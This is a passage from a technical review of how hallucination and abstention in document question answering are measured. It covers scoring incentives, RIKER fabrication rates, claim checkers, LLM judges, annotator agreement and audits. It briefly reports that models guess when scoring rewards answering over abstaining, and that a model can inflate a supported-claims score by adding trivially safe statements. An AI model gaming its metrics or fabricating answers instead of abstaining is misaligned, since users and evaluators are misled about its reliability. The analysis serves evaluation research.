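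| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, even though it cuts GPT-5's wrong answers by two thirds. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question. When they did, the models abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. But without the safeguard, all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than a model would score by never answering.

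The experiment shows that ordinary scoring would favour a model that guesses more, but not how much of today's guessing comes from that scoring. Measuring this would require training the same model under different scoring rules.

### Where the plausible guesses come from

Kalai and colleagues also explain why a model has false but plausible answers to offer in the first place. They compare writing text with the simpler task of judging whether a given text is valid. Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Any model can serve as a judge if one counts a text as valid when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. The test for this judge is half valid texts and half errors chosen at random. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the rate at which the model writes errors satisfies

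$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The factor of two is easiest to see for an error that the judge mistakes for valid text. That error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model must write it with a probability above $1/|E|$, at least twice as much. The judge can also reject valid text because the model gives it too little probability. Since probabilities sum to one, the missing probability goes to errors, apart from the two small terms at the end. The quantity $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text overall, and it is normally small after the initial training.

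The lower bound on errors after initial training matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A private lease doesn't appear in the training text at all, and no pattern reveals its notice period. But the model was trained on many other leases, so it can easily produce a plausible answer such as "three months".

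The result doesn't mean that a finished model must fabricate answers. According to OpenAI's summary of this research, *Why language models hallucinate*, some questions will always be unanswerable, but models can abstain from answering them.

### Sufficient context

To abstain at the right time, a model must recognize when its documents don't contain the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient for a question if it supports some plausible answer. Applying this test doesn't require knowing the true answer, and a context that supports a false answer can still be sufficient. If the question is about unit 12's notice period, a summary sheet that wrongly gives it as forty-five days is sufficient. Two different notice clauses that name no unit are insufficient, because nothing shows which one applies.

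Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled contexts as sufficient or insufficient, after agreeing with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples. Several models then answered questions from three public datasets. With insufficient context, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, yet 35% to 62% of their answers were correct. In many of these correct answers, the model filled the gap from memory. For example, a context might list the actresses in a film, and the model might already know which of them played a certain television role. Other correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and some resulted from labelling mistakes.

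Joren and colleagues advise against making a model abstain whenever the context is insufficient, because it would lose these correct answers. They combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer, which raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 10%. Training models on examples with the answer "I don't know" worked less well, and the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. For a private archive, though, always abstaining when the context is insufficient would lose few correct answers, since a model can't recall the notice period of unit 12 from its training.

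Supplying documents also made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the documents often contained the answer. But Joren and colleagues suspect that the mere presence of text makes a model more confident.

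Newer models in *DeclineCraft* changed in the opposite direction. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model correctly abstained.

| Model | No retrieval | One search | Repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 42.0 | 59.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0 | 70.3 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 77.7 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0 | 87.7 | 84.0 |
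| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 6.7 | 73.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7 | 71.3 | 66.7 |

Retrieval made these models more likely to decline unanswerable questions, but they didn't refuse everything. After one search, Gemini 3 Flash still attempted 95.1% of the answerable questions. When models didn't decline an unanswerable question, they sometimes denied its premise instead of inventing an answer. These denials made up 32.4% of responses without retrieval and 13.8% with one search.

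The two sets of results are hard to compare because Joren and colleagues counted abstentions on questions that had answers, while *DeclineCraft* counted them on questions that had none.

### Near misses

A larger corpus could make abstaining harder by supplying hard distractors, passages that look like an answer but aren't one. Suppose the manager asks for the pet deposit in the lease of unit 12, which has no pet clause. In an archive of five leases, the ten best matches might include one pet clause from another unit, a few clauses about rent and an invoice for carpet cleaning, and fairly obviously none of them answers the question. In an archive of 5,000 leases, all ten could be pet clauses with a sum of money in each, and some might name no unit. This context would look much more like an answer, though it is just as insufficient.

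All six models in the table abstained less often after repeated searches than after a single search, which fits this idea. Further searches may have brought in more passages that seemed relevant. But a model might also be more inclined to answer after a long search, whatever it finds, and the size of the corpus didn't change.

None of the experiments described so far tests the hypothesis directly. A direct test would use questions with no answer in the corpus, gradually add documents of the same kind, and keep the number and length of the retrieved passages fixed. If the hypothesis is right, the model would abstain less often as the corpus grows.

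### RIKER

The largest tests of fabrication skip the search and put the whole collection in the prompt. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) introduced RIKER, which generates documents from known answers. A program fills a database with made-up people, companies, dates and sums of money, then uses templates to turn the records into commercial leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. The same people appear across the documents, as they would in a real company. Because the database holds every fact, a program can grade a model's answers without an LLM judge.

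Two kinds of question test for fabrication. One asks about a person or company that appears in no document but whose name comes from the same pool as the real names. The other asks for an optional detail that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The correct replies are "Unknown" and "N/A", or equivalents.

The first study had only about eleven such questions at 32,000 tokens, too few for reliable rates. Qwen3 Next fabricated on 40.9% of them, but on only 9.6% at 128,000 tokens. An expanded set of 600 questions gave 19.9% for the same model. (The paper places this test at 128,000 tokens in one passage and 32,000 in a table, and its token counts fit the shorter length.)

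Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. He tested 35 open-weight models at a context length of 32,000 tokens, 26 of them at 128,000 and 11 at 200,000. Each model answered every question eight times at each of four temperature settings. The published percentages are consistent with 126 fabrication questions at 32,000 tokens.

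The table gives the lowest fabrication rate that selected models achieved at any setting.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 5.06% | 9.72% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
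| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.20% | 16.88% | 27.52% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 25.30% | 29.79% | 26.02% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.44% | 52.22% | 52.09% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | not tested |

At 32,000 tokens of context, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of the questions whose answers were not in the documents. Most of the other leading models did so on 5% to 7%, and the median model on about 25%. These rates are best cases, because Roig chose each model's most favourable temperature and hardware after seeing the results.

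### How much the rates rise with length

Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of context, the lowest achievable fabrication rate rose in 19 of the 26 models and fell in seven. The median change was a rise of about 4 percentage points, which does not fit Roig's conclusion that fabrication rises steeply as the context grows. For DeepSeek V3.1, MiniMax M2 and Qwen3 Next, the rise was about one point or less. Rises this small could be chance, since another model's rate differed by 2.4 points between two servers with the same hardware.

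The rise was clearer at 200,000 tokens, where all eleven models fabricated more often than at 32,000. Qwen3 4B's rate rose by less than a percentage point, while Qwen3 Coder 480B's more than doubled.

Roig also reports that no model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens. But only five models were below 10% at 128,000, and Roig didn't test four of them (GLM 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and the two MiniMax models) at 200,000 because they didn't natively support that length. The fifth, Qwen3 Next, exceeded 10% by a quarter of a percentage point. The result is therefore weak evidence about what the best open models could do with a longer window.

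The longer prompts in the first study also held more leases. The number rose from 10 to 60 as the prompts grew from 110 documents at 32,000 tokens to 369 at 128,000 and 637 at 200,000. For a question about a missing pet deposit, the longer prompts therefore contained more pet clauses that could be mistaken for the answer. The rise in fabrication could come from length, from these near misses or from both. The cause matters to a developer choosing between shorter prompts and better labels, though not to a manager who pastes in more leases. Padding the 110 documents with unrelated text up to 200,000 tokens would help to separate the effect of length from that of near misses.

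Roig describes every specific answer about an absent person or company as definitely fabricated. That is correct under the definition used here, but the model may have copied the answer from elsewhere in the documents. If asked for the rent of a tenant who doesn't exist, it could give the rent of a tenant with a similar name. If a tenant's pet deposit is missing, it could give another tenant's. RIKER's fabrication score combines invented answers with answers taken from the wrong source, and a larger collection contains more figures to copy.

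### The collapse of GLM 4.6

The share of questions on which GLM 4.6 fabricated an answer rose from 7.04% to 13.75% at 128,000 tokens, then jumped to 69.53% at 200,000. Its successor, GLM 4.7, also deteriorated suddenly between those two lengths.

This may be a failure near the limit of the context window rather than a general effect of length. The prompts in the first study averaged about 200,000 tokens, and Roig describes GLM 4.6 as nominally supporting that length. Neither study gives the model's exact context window, so it is uncertain how close the prompts came to the limit. They probably didn't exceed it, because every model had room for at least 25,000 tokens of output.

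Besides failing to abstain, GLM 4.6 became less accurate on facts found in a single document, dropping from 93.6% to 47.3% in the first study, and it sometimes repeated itself until the system cut it off. Because of these broader failures, its results aren't good evidence about why a working model invents answers. Tests at 150,000 and 175,000 tokens would show whether the decline was gradual or began close to the limit.

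### Finding facts and refusing to invent them

A model that accurately finds facts in documents may still invent answers when the documents hold none. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90.18% of questions about facts in a single document but invented answers to 49.50% of the questions the documents didn't answer. GLM 4.5 Air scored 91.47% on the first kind of question and invented answers to only 3.37% of the second. The two models would score nearly the same on a test with only answerable questions.

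Across the 35 models, the published scores at 32,000 tokens give a correlation of about −0.7 between finding facts and fabricating, which is stronger than the weak correlation Roig describes. Models that are better at finding facts generally fabricate less, but there are large exceptions, and Llama 3.1 70B is one of the largest.

Model size doesn't explain the exceptions. In the Llama 3.1 family, the 8-billion-parameter model fabricated answers to 39.98% of the questions, the 70-billion model to 49.50% and the 405-billion model to 26.51%. Roig suggests that the difference comes from how developers train their models. This would fit the incentive argument, although neither study examined the training.

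The wording of the questions may also affect how often models invent answers. Some RIKER questions include an instruction to reply with only a number, which could lead the model to give one unless the prompt also makes clear that "Unknown" is acceptable.

### Temperature

Developers often set the sampling temperature to zero, hoping to reduce hallucinations. At zero, the system always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less likely tokens more often. Roig found that a temperature above zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, and concluded that a temperature of zero can increase hallucination for most models.

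The count doesn't support that conclusion. Roig compared a temperature of zero with three higher settings (0.4, 0.7 and 1.0). If temperature made no difference, a higher setting would still be best in about three quarters of the 90 cases. Zero was best in 42, almost twice the 22 or 23 expected by chance. The differences were also often small.

A better reason to avoid a temperature of zero with very long prompts is that a model that always picks the most likely token can get stuck repeating itself. With 128,000-token prompts, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14.05% of its responses at a temperature of zero and 2.05% at a temperature of 1. However, readers can spot repetition easily, which is not true of an invented notice period.

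### Proprietary models

Roig tested no proprietary models, and the closest evidence on them conflicts with Roig's findings. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that fabrication stayed flat as the context grew, while refusals rose. Its refusal figures come from questions with a false premise, such as why clause 17 requires a hundred days' notice, when the clause actually requires sixty. Claude Haiku refused none of these questions at 2,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 78.8% at 512,000. Gemini Flash refused at most 4.2% at the four shortest lengths, then 35.0% and 25.0% at the two longest.

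In Chroma's tests on long chat histories, older Claude models similarly abstained more when they received the full history. More refusals mean fewer invented answers, but a model that refuses more readily may also miss answers that are in the text. When a question rests on a false premise, correcting the premise is better than refusing to answer.

Proprietary models may also invent answers. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash failed to abstain on nearly 30% of the unanswerable questions in *DeclineCraft* after one search, though some of those responses denied the premise. Both are small models by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may do better. RIKER could allow a direct comparison, because its program can generate new documents and questions at any length up to the full context windows of current models.

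## Judging whether the documents support a claim

Every hallucination rate is calculated from many judgments about whether the documents support a claim. The manager can check one answer about unit 12 by reading the lease, but developers usually automate the work when there are thousands of answers. A program splits each answer into claims, finds passages that might support them, checks whether they do, and combines the judgments.

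### Checking a lease answer

Suppose the 2024 lease of unit 12 began on 1 March 2024, and clause 17 bars either party from giving notice in the first year. The model tells the manager: "Either party may end the 2024 lease of unit 12 on sixty days' written notice. It can't be given in the first year, so the lease can end on 30 April 2025 at the earliest." The answer is correct, and a good split would produce three claims:

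- Either party may end the 2024 lease of unit 12 on sixty days' written notice.
- Neither party may give that notice in the first year of the lease.
- The lease can end on 30 April 2025 at the earliest.

A bad split can change what the checker tests. If the second claim is left as "It can't be given in the first year", nothing shows what "it" is, and a clause about rent reductions might match. If the first claim loses the words "the 2024 lease of unit 12", any lease with a sixty-day period supports it. Lost qualifiers do the most harm when the answer is wrong, because the checker can then accept it. The lease of unit 21 fully supports "The notice period is thirty days", but no document supports "The 2024 lease of unit 12 has a notice period of thirty days". Splitting that claim too finely has the same effect, because the archive supports both "Unit 12 has a 2024 lease" and "A lease has a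 notice period of thirty days".

The program then looks for evidence, often with the same kind of search that retrieved passages for the model. This search can miss clause 17 for the same reasons, which makes a correct claim look unsupported. A program that checks one passage at a time will also reject the claim about 30 April, because the evidence for it is in both clause 17 and the start date on the first page.

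The test is whether a passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. The passage contradicts the claim if the two can't both be true, and otherwise it is neutral. It is hard to decide how much reasoning to allow. A checker that looks for matching words will reject the date of 30 April, because that date has to be worked out. If the checker allows loose paraphrase, it may accept "two months' notice", which would move the date to 1 May.

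Finally, the program combines the verdicts. A common score is the share of supported claims, so this answer scores two thirds if the checker wrongly rejects the date. A stricter rule fails the whole answer if any part of it fails. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) applies the strict rule to its TRIVIA+ dataset of 3,224 answers, which models wrote from reference texts. The strict rule penalizes long answers. If a checker wrongly rejects one supported claim in ten, independently each time, an answer with ten supported claims passes 35% of the time. When the score is the share of supported claims, a model can raise it by adding safe statements such as "Unit 12 has a lease".

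Splitting doesn't always make the verdict more accurate. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared claim-by-claim checks with checks of whole summaries on four datasets that people had labelled. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's success rates on supported and unsupported summaries. Random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 73.0% on separate claims and about 77% on whole summaries, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.8% on separate claims and less than 59% on whole summaries. The prompts also differed, which could have affected the results, but a strong model may lose useful information when it sees a claim without the surrounding text. With separate verdicts, the manager at least knows which sentence to look up.

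### More passages, more chances to accept a false claim

Suppose a claim is unsupported, and the test has a probability $f$ of wrongly accepting it against any one passage. If these errors are independent, the probability of at least one false acceptance among $n$ passages is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

| Passages checked | With a 1% error rate per passage | With a 0.01% error rate per passage |
|---|---|---|
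| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 5% |

A test that is right 99% of the time on each passage accepts almost every unsupported claim when it checks the claim against 500 passages. Keeping the risk of accepting an unsupported claim at 5% requires an error rate of about one in ten thousand per passage.

In practice the errors aren't independent or equally likely. As with search, 500 notice clauses from other leases add far more risk than 500 invoices. If the claim also no longer mentions unit 12, accepting it isn't a random error, because another lease does specify thirty days.

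A developer can reduce the risk of accepting an unsupported claim by testing each claim only against the passage that the answer cites, or against the few best matches. This also causes more false rejections, because the evidence may be in another passage. Alternatively, the developer can put all the passages into one prompt and ask for a single verdict. With 500 passages, this replaces 500 tests with one, but the checker must process a much longer text.

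Checkers seem to get worse as the reference text gets longer. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues measured six detectors by F1, which here combines the share of hallucinated answers a detector finds with the share of its flags that are right. All six scored lower on longer texts. An LLM judge's F1 was 0.712 with reference texts under 1,000 characters and 0.621 with those over 5,000. The F1 of a version of Mistral-7B that they had trained on labelled answers fell from 0.725 to 0.504. F1 also depends on the proportion of answers that are hallucinated, so some of the drop could be due to a different proportion among the longer texts. Even 5,000 characters is only about a sixth of the lease of unit 12. Another detector, which works from a model's internal attention, couldn't process 14% to 22% of the answers because the texts were too long.

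### When most flags are wrong

Even a fairly accurate checker raises many false alarms if hallucinations are rare. For example, a checker might flag 80% of unsupported claims (its sensitivity) and pass 90% of supported ones (its specificity). If 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, it flags 40 of them, along with 95 of the 950 supported claims. Only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct.

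With $\pi$ for the share of unsupported claims, $s$ for sensitivity and $c$ for specificity, the share of claims flagged is

$$m = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$$

and the share of flags that are right, known as precision, is $s\pi/m$. The table keeps the same checker and changes only how common unsupported claims are.

| Claims that are unsupported | Claims flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.7% | 7% |
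| 5% | 13.5% | 30% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 67% |
| 35% | 34.5% | 81% |

Low rates are realistic. The datasets that make up *RAGBench* (2024), a collection for testing RAG systems, contain between 1% and 20% hallucinations.

A detector's precision on a test set can therefore be misleading. On question-answering examples from *RAGTruth*, 64% of the trained Mistral model's flags were correct. The model's other published scores imply that about 18% of those answers were hallucinated and that its specificity was about 91%. If only 5% had been hallucinated, about 30% of its flags would have been correct. The same change would lower the LLM judge's precision on these examples from 48% to about 18%.

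Errors like those of the checker in the table can also distort experiments on corpus size. If a larger archive raised the true rate of unsupported claims from 1% to 5%, the measured rate would rise only from 10.7% to 13.5%, so a fivefold increase would look modest. Checker errors can also create an apparent effect of size when the true rate hasn't changed. If longer contexts lowered the checker's specificity from 90% to 85% while the true rate stayed at 5%, the share of claims flagged would rise from 13.5% to about 18%. Searching a larger corpus for support would have the opposite effect, because the checker would wrongly accept more unsupported claims and the measured rate would fall.

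### Human annotators

Human labels are the usual standard for judging checkers, but people disagree as well. Two people independently labelled each response in *RAGTruth*, with a third review when they differed considerably. Niu and colleagues report that the two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses when deciding whether there was any hallucination, but on only 78.8% when marking which words were wrong. They disagreed even though the reference texts averaged only 381 words and the annotators had degrees in English, communications or related fields.

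Longer texts are harder to judge. For TRIVIA+, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues gave 18 annotators two rounds of training, after which a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The researchers therefore collected up to six labels per sentence and removed the weakest annotators partway through. If three people each have a 77% chance of being right about a yes-or-no label and err independently, their majority is right about 87% of the time. A text that confuses one reader will often confuse the others, so the real gain is probably smaller.

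Even experts can disagree about whether a document supports a claim. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, label summaries of short passages by ten models. They measured the annotators' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When the annotators worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. After they discussed their disagreements, it reached 0.679 for distinguishing unwanted hallucinations from acceptable summaries.

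Some of these disputes were about what to tolerate. *FaithBench* labels a hallucination "benign" if it is unsupported but true or reasonable enough that a reader would accept it, and "questionable" if people could fairly disagree about it. The results depend heavily on which labels are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 49% of its summaries, which put it fourth among the ten models. When questionable and benign hallucinations were also counted, its rate rose to 84% and it tied for seventh. These rates are high partly because Bao and colleagues chose difficult cases.

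### Trained detectors and LLM judges

Automatic checkers come in two main kinds. A trained detector is a model, often a small one, that has learned from labelled examples. An LLM judge is a general model that receives the documents, the answer and grading instructions.

In 2024, training gave judges a clear advantage. On *RAGTruth*, GPT-4-turbo found 97.9% of the hallucinated responses, but only 46.9% of the responses it flagged were hallucinated. A 13-billion-parameter Llama model that Niu and colleagues had trained on the dataset found 80.7%, and 76.9% of its flags were correct. Both models were much worse at locating the hallucinated text within a response. Of the text GPT-4-turbo marked, 18.4% was hallucinated, compared with 55.6% for the trained model.

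An imperfect detector can still be useful. Niu and colleagues used their detector to choose between two models' responses to the same prompt. With two weaker models, picking at random gave a hallucination rate of 52.4%, and picking the response with fewer flagged passages gave 41.1%. Accepting only responses with no flags lowered the rate to 19.3% but left 122 of 450 prompts without an acceptable response.

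By 2026, models trained to judge support had lost most of their advantage over prompted models. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a carefully written prompt, scored lower than their trained Mistral model on *RAGTruth* questions (an F1 of 0.617 against 0.671) but higher on TRIVIA+ (0.694 against 0.663). Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so current models may do better.

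Detectors did particularly badly on *FaithBench*, where the best balanced accuracy was 58%. Bao and colleagues had selected summaries on which five popular detectors disagreed. When detectors disagree about a yes-or-no question, at least one of them is wrong, so this selection lowered the five detectors' accuracy. Several detectors not used in the selection also scored between 50% and 58%, which suggests that the summaries really were hard. The result is weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary summaries. When Tamber and colleagues later left out the benign and questionable cases, the best score without labelled examples rose to 68.8%.

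They also developed FaithJudge, a judge that is given other summaries of the same article, labelled by people, before it grades a new one. With nine such examples, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. It flagged 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones. This works well for a fixed benchmark, where the same labelled articles can be used to test every new model. It would help the property manager much less, because somebody would first have to label several answers about the same lease.

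### When the judge is also a language model

Judges need to be checked against human labels, because labels from another language model can make a judge look much better than it is. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues gave a judge three labelled examples and scored it on TRIVIA+ against both kinds of label. Its F1 was only 0.692 against the human labels but 0.929 against the language model's, largely because the judge and the model that produced the labels made mostly the same mistakes.

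The corpus-size experiment by Levy and colleagues relies heavily on one judge, GPT-5.1, which also wrote the answers. When they compared GPT-5.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the faithfulness scores changed but the four RAG systems kept the same ranking. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.7 graded 220 examples under the same instructions as GPT-5.1. Their scores had a correlation of 0.44 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.35.

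Kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

When bad answers are rare, two judges can agree on a high percentage of answers but agree little about which ones are bad. If each judge accepts half of the answers, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.35 means they agree on 67.5%. If each accepts 90%, chance agreement is 82%, and the same kappa means they agree on about 88%.

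Levy and colleagues treat their exact scores as approximate and base their main conclusions on rankings. This is reasonable for choosing between systems, but it gives less support to their finding that faithfulness doesn't decline as the corpus grows. Two judges can rank four systems the same way and still disagree about whether one system improves between 5,000 and 200,000 documents. Regrading the answers from every corpus size with a second judge would test whether the finding depends on the choice of judge.

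The order in which judges read the answers can also affect their verdicts. In *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, Kim and Lee (2025) had GPT-4o compare each model answer with an expert's answer twice, reversing the order the second time, and recorded the case as inconclusive if the verdicts differed. This removes some of the effect of order, but not any bias GPT-4o may have toward its own writing, and GPT-4o had written half of the answers.

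### Leaderboards

Vectara, a company that sells RAG systems, has run a public hallucination leaderboard since 2023. Each model summarizes short passages, with a median length of 217 words, using only the information in them. Vectara's detector, HHEM, then estimates the share of summaries that contain hallucinations. By May 2025 the leaderboard covered more than 130 models and used HHEM-2.1-Open. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, launched a second leaderboard based on FaithJudge.

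The company has a commercial interest in the results, since it says many of its customers regard hallucination as a critical problem. But it reported that its own detector, HHEM-2.1-Open, averaged 65.8% balanced accuracy on whole summaries across the four datasets, compared with 77.4% for GPT-4o at its best.

Because of false alarms, even a model that never hallucinates will have a nonzero hallucination rate on any such leaderboard. If the detector's specificity is 90%, that rate will be 10%. The order of the models can still be right if false alarms are about equally common for all of them. The human labels in *FaithBench* gave a ranking broadly similar to Vectara's, although most of the study's team worked at Vectara and the summaries came from Vectara's leaderboard.

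FACTS Grounding, another leaderboard, combines the verdicts of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Using judges from three companies should reduce the influence of any one judge's bias, but it may not add much accuracy. Tamber and colleagues had three models vote as FaithJudges, and the vote scored 80.7%. GPT-4o, the best of the three, scored 79.5% alone, and o3-mini alone scored more than three points higher than the vote.

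Vectara's leaderboard also doesn't test how well a model handles a large archive. Each summary is based on one short passage, so the model doesn't have to search or tell the right document from others. A model could score very well there and still answer from the wrong document in a large archive, for example by reporting the notice period of unit 21.

### Starting from known answers

A test can avoid many of these difficulties if its designers choose the facts first and write the documents afterwards, as RIKER does. Graders then don't have to search hundreds of documents for evidence, and grading is as reliable for a long prompt as for a short one. Researchers can also add documents while keeping the questions and correct answers fixed, as a test of corpus size requires.

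Such tests are less realistic because leases made from a template lack the handwritten amendments, bad scans and contradictory summary sheets of a real archive unless someone adds them. The questions also need answers that a program can compare with a stored value. This works for a notice period, but not for a paragraph that advises a tenant on when to leave and omits the first-year restriction.

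Planting errors in the answers departs more seriously from practice. For the dataset HaluEval, researchers asked a language model to write hallucinated answers. The Mistral detector that Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained on these had an F1 of 0.996, against 0.671 and 0.663 on two datasets with natural errors. In their plots, the planted errors cluster apart from correct answers, while natural errors are mixed in with correct answers. A detector can therefore score almost perfectly by learning what planted errors look like. RIKER avoids this particular problem because only its documents are artificial, and the models make their own mistakes.

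### What the rates in audits count

Audits of real tools and realistic tasks report very different hallucination rates, partly because they count different things. According to Kim and Lee, the legal scholars Magesh and colleagues found that even legal research tools described as "hallucination-free" hallucinated in one of six answers. They classify misrepresented documents, invented precedents and general falsehoods as hallucinations, so an answer can count as one without conflicting with a document that the tool retrieved. Kim and Lee don't give the number of answers behind the figure, so its precision is unclear. With 60 answers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 28%, and with 600, from about 14% to 20%.

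The hospital audit covers Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarizes patients' records. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, who collected 706 summaries from a seven-hospital system. They built an automated detector that splits summaries into small units of content, and used 35 summaries to develop and validate it. In the other 671, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units, or about seven of the sixty units in an average summary.

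A flag means only that the detector classified a unit as unsupported, although Yesil Science describes the flagged units as fabricated. Physicians checked the detector on five summaries and agreed with it on 96.95% of 295 units, which leaves nine disagreements. If disagreement were equally common in the other summaries, the rate by the physicians' standard would be between about 8.7% and 14.8%, toward the low end if the detector's errors were mostly false alarms and toward the high end if they were mostly misses. Five summaries is a small sample for that estimate. The tool also used an average of only 5.8% of a patient's notes. A unit with no support in those notes might have support elsewhere in the record, so the rate depends on which notes the detector searched.

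Other medical studies use different units. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, counted whole summaries by GPT-4. Asgari and colleagues counted sentences in clinical notes, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* counted responses from a tool for primary care in Africa. That paper's definition of hallucination includes clinical inaccuracy, such as treating a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal at Nairobi's altitude, so a response with a medical error can count as a hallucination even if it reports the patient's record correctly.

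| Audit or study | Unit counted | Number of units | Share hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentence | 12,999 | 1.47% |
| Primary care tool | Response | 1,469 | 3.4% |
| Hospital records tool | Small unit of content | 40,452 | 11.79% (flagged) |
| Legal research tools | Answer | Not given by Kim and Lee | About 17% |
| Kornblith | Summary | 100 | 42% |

The lowest and highest rates in the table could describe equally reliable models. If 1.47% of sentences are hallucinated, independently of one another, a 37-sentence summary has a 42% chance of containing at least one hallucinated sentence. The rate per answer is more useful to the manager if a single error would make a notice invalid, while the rate per sentence is more useful for estimating how much text will need correcting.

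None of these rates shows an effect of corpus size, because each is an average across whatever documents the tools or models had. The hospital data could be a starting point, since some patients have far more notes than others. But patients with long records are often sicker and harder to summarize, so a difference in error rates between short and long records might not be due to length. It would be better to summarize the same patients' records with and without additional notes and have physicians check both versions.

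## Telling whether the model used the document or its memory

A checker that finds "sixty days" in clause 17 shows that the document supports the model's answer, but not that the model relied on the document. Reliance means that the answer came from the document and would change if the document did. An answer can be supported by the document without relying on it, or rely on the document without being supported by it.

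| | The model relied on the document | The model answered from memory |
|---|---|---|
| The document supports the answer | It reads clause 17 and answers "sixty days" | It remembers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a supplied page that agrees |
| The document doesn't support the answer | It mistakes the landlord's 24-hour inspection notice for the notice period | It ignores clause 17, answers "three months" because many leases have that term, and cites clause 17 anyway |

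Support checks can catch both errors in the bottom row, but they can't tell the two answers in the top row apart. The difference matters when a document changes. Suppose the archive includes a published housing rule that requires sixty days' notice of a rent increase, and the model learned the rule in training. The legislature then extends the period to ninety days, and a clerk replaces the file. A model that relies on the file now answers ninety, while one that had been answering from memory still answers sixty, even though it passed every test on the old file.

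### Citations added afterwards

A citation may show only that a document agrees with an answer the model had already finished. In *MegaMem* (2026), a system for searching very large collections, the model completes its answer before a separate module selects the retrieved documents that support it. The module cuts the average number of reported documents from 5.00 to 2.31 without affecting answer quality. The resulting list helps a reader check the answer, but it is not evidence that the model relied on those documents.

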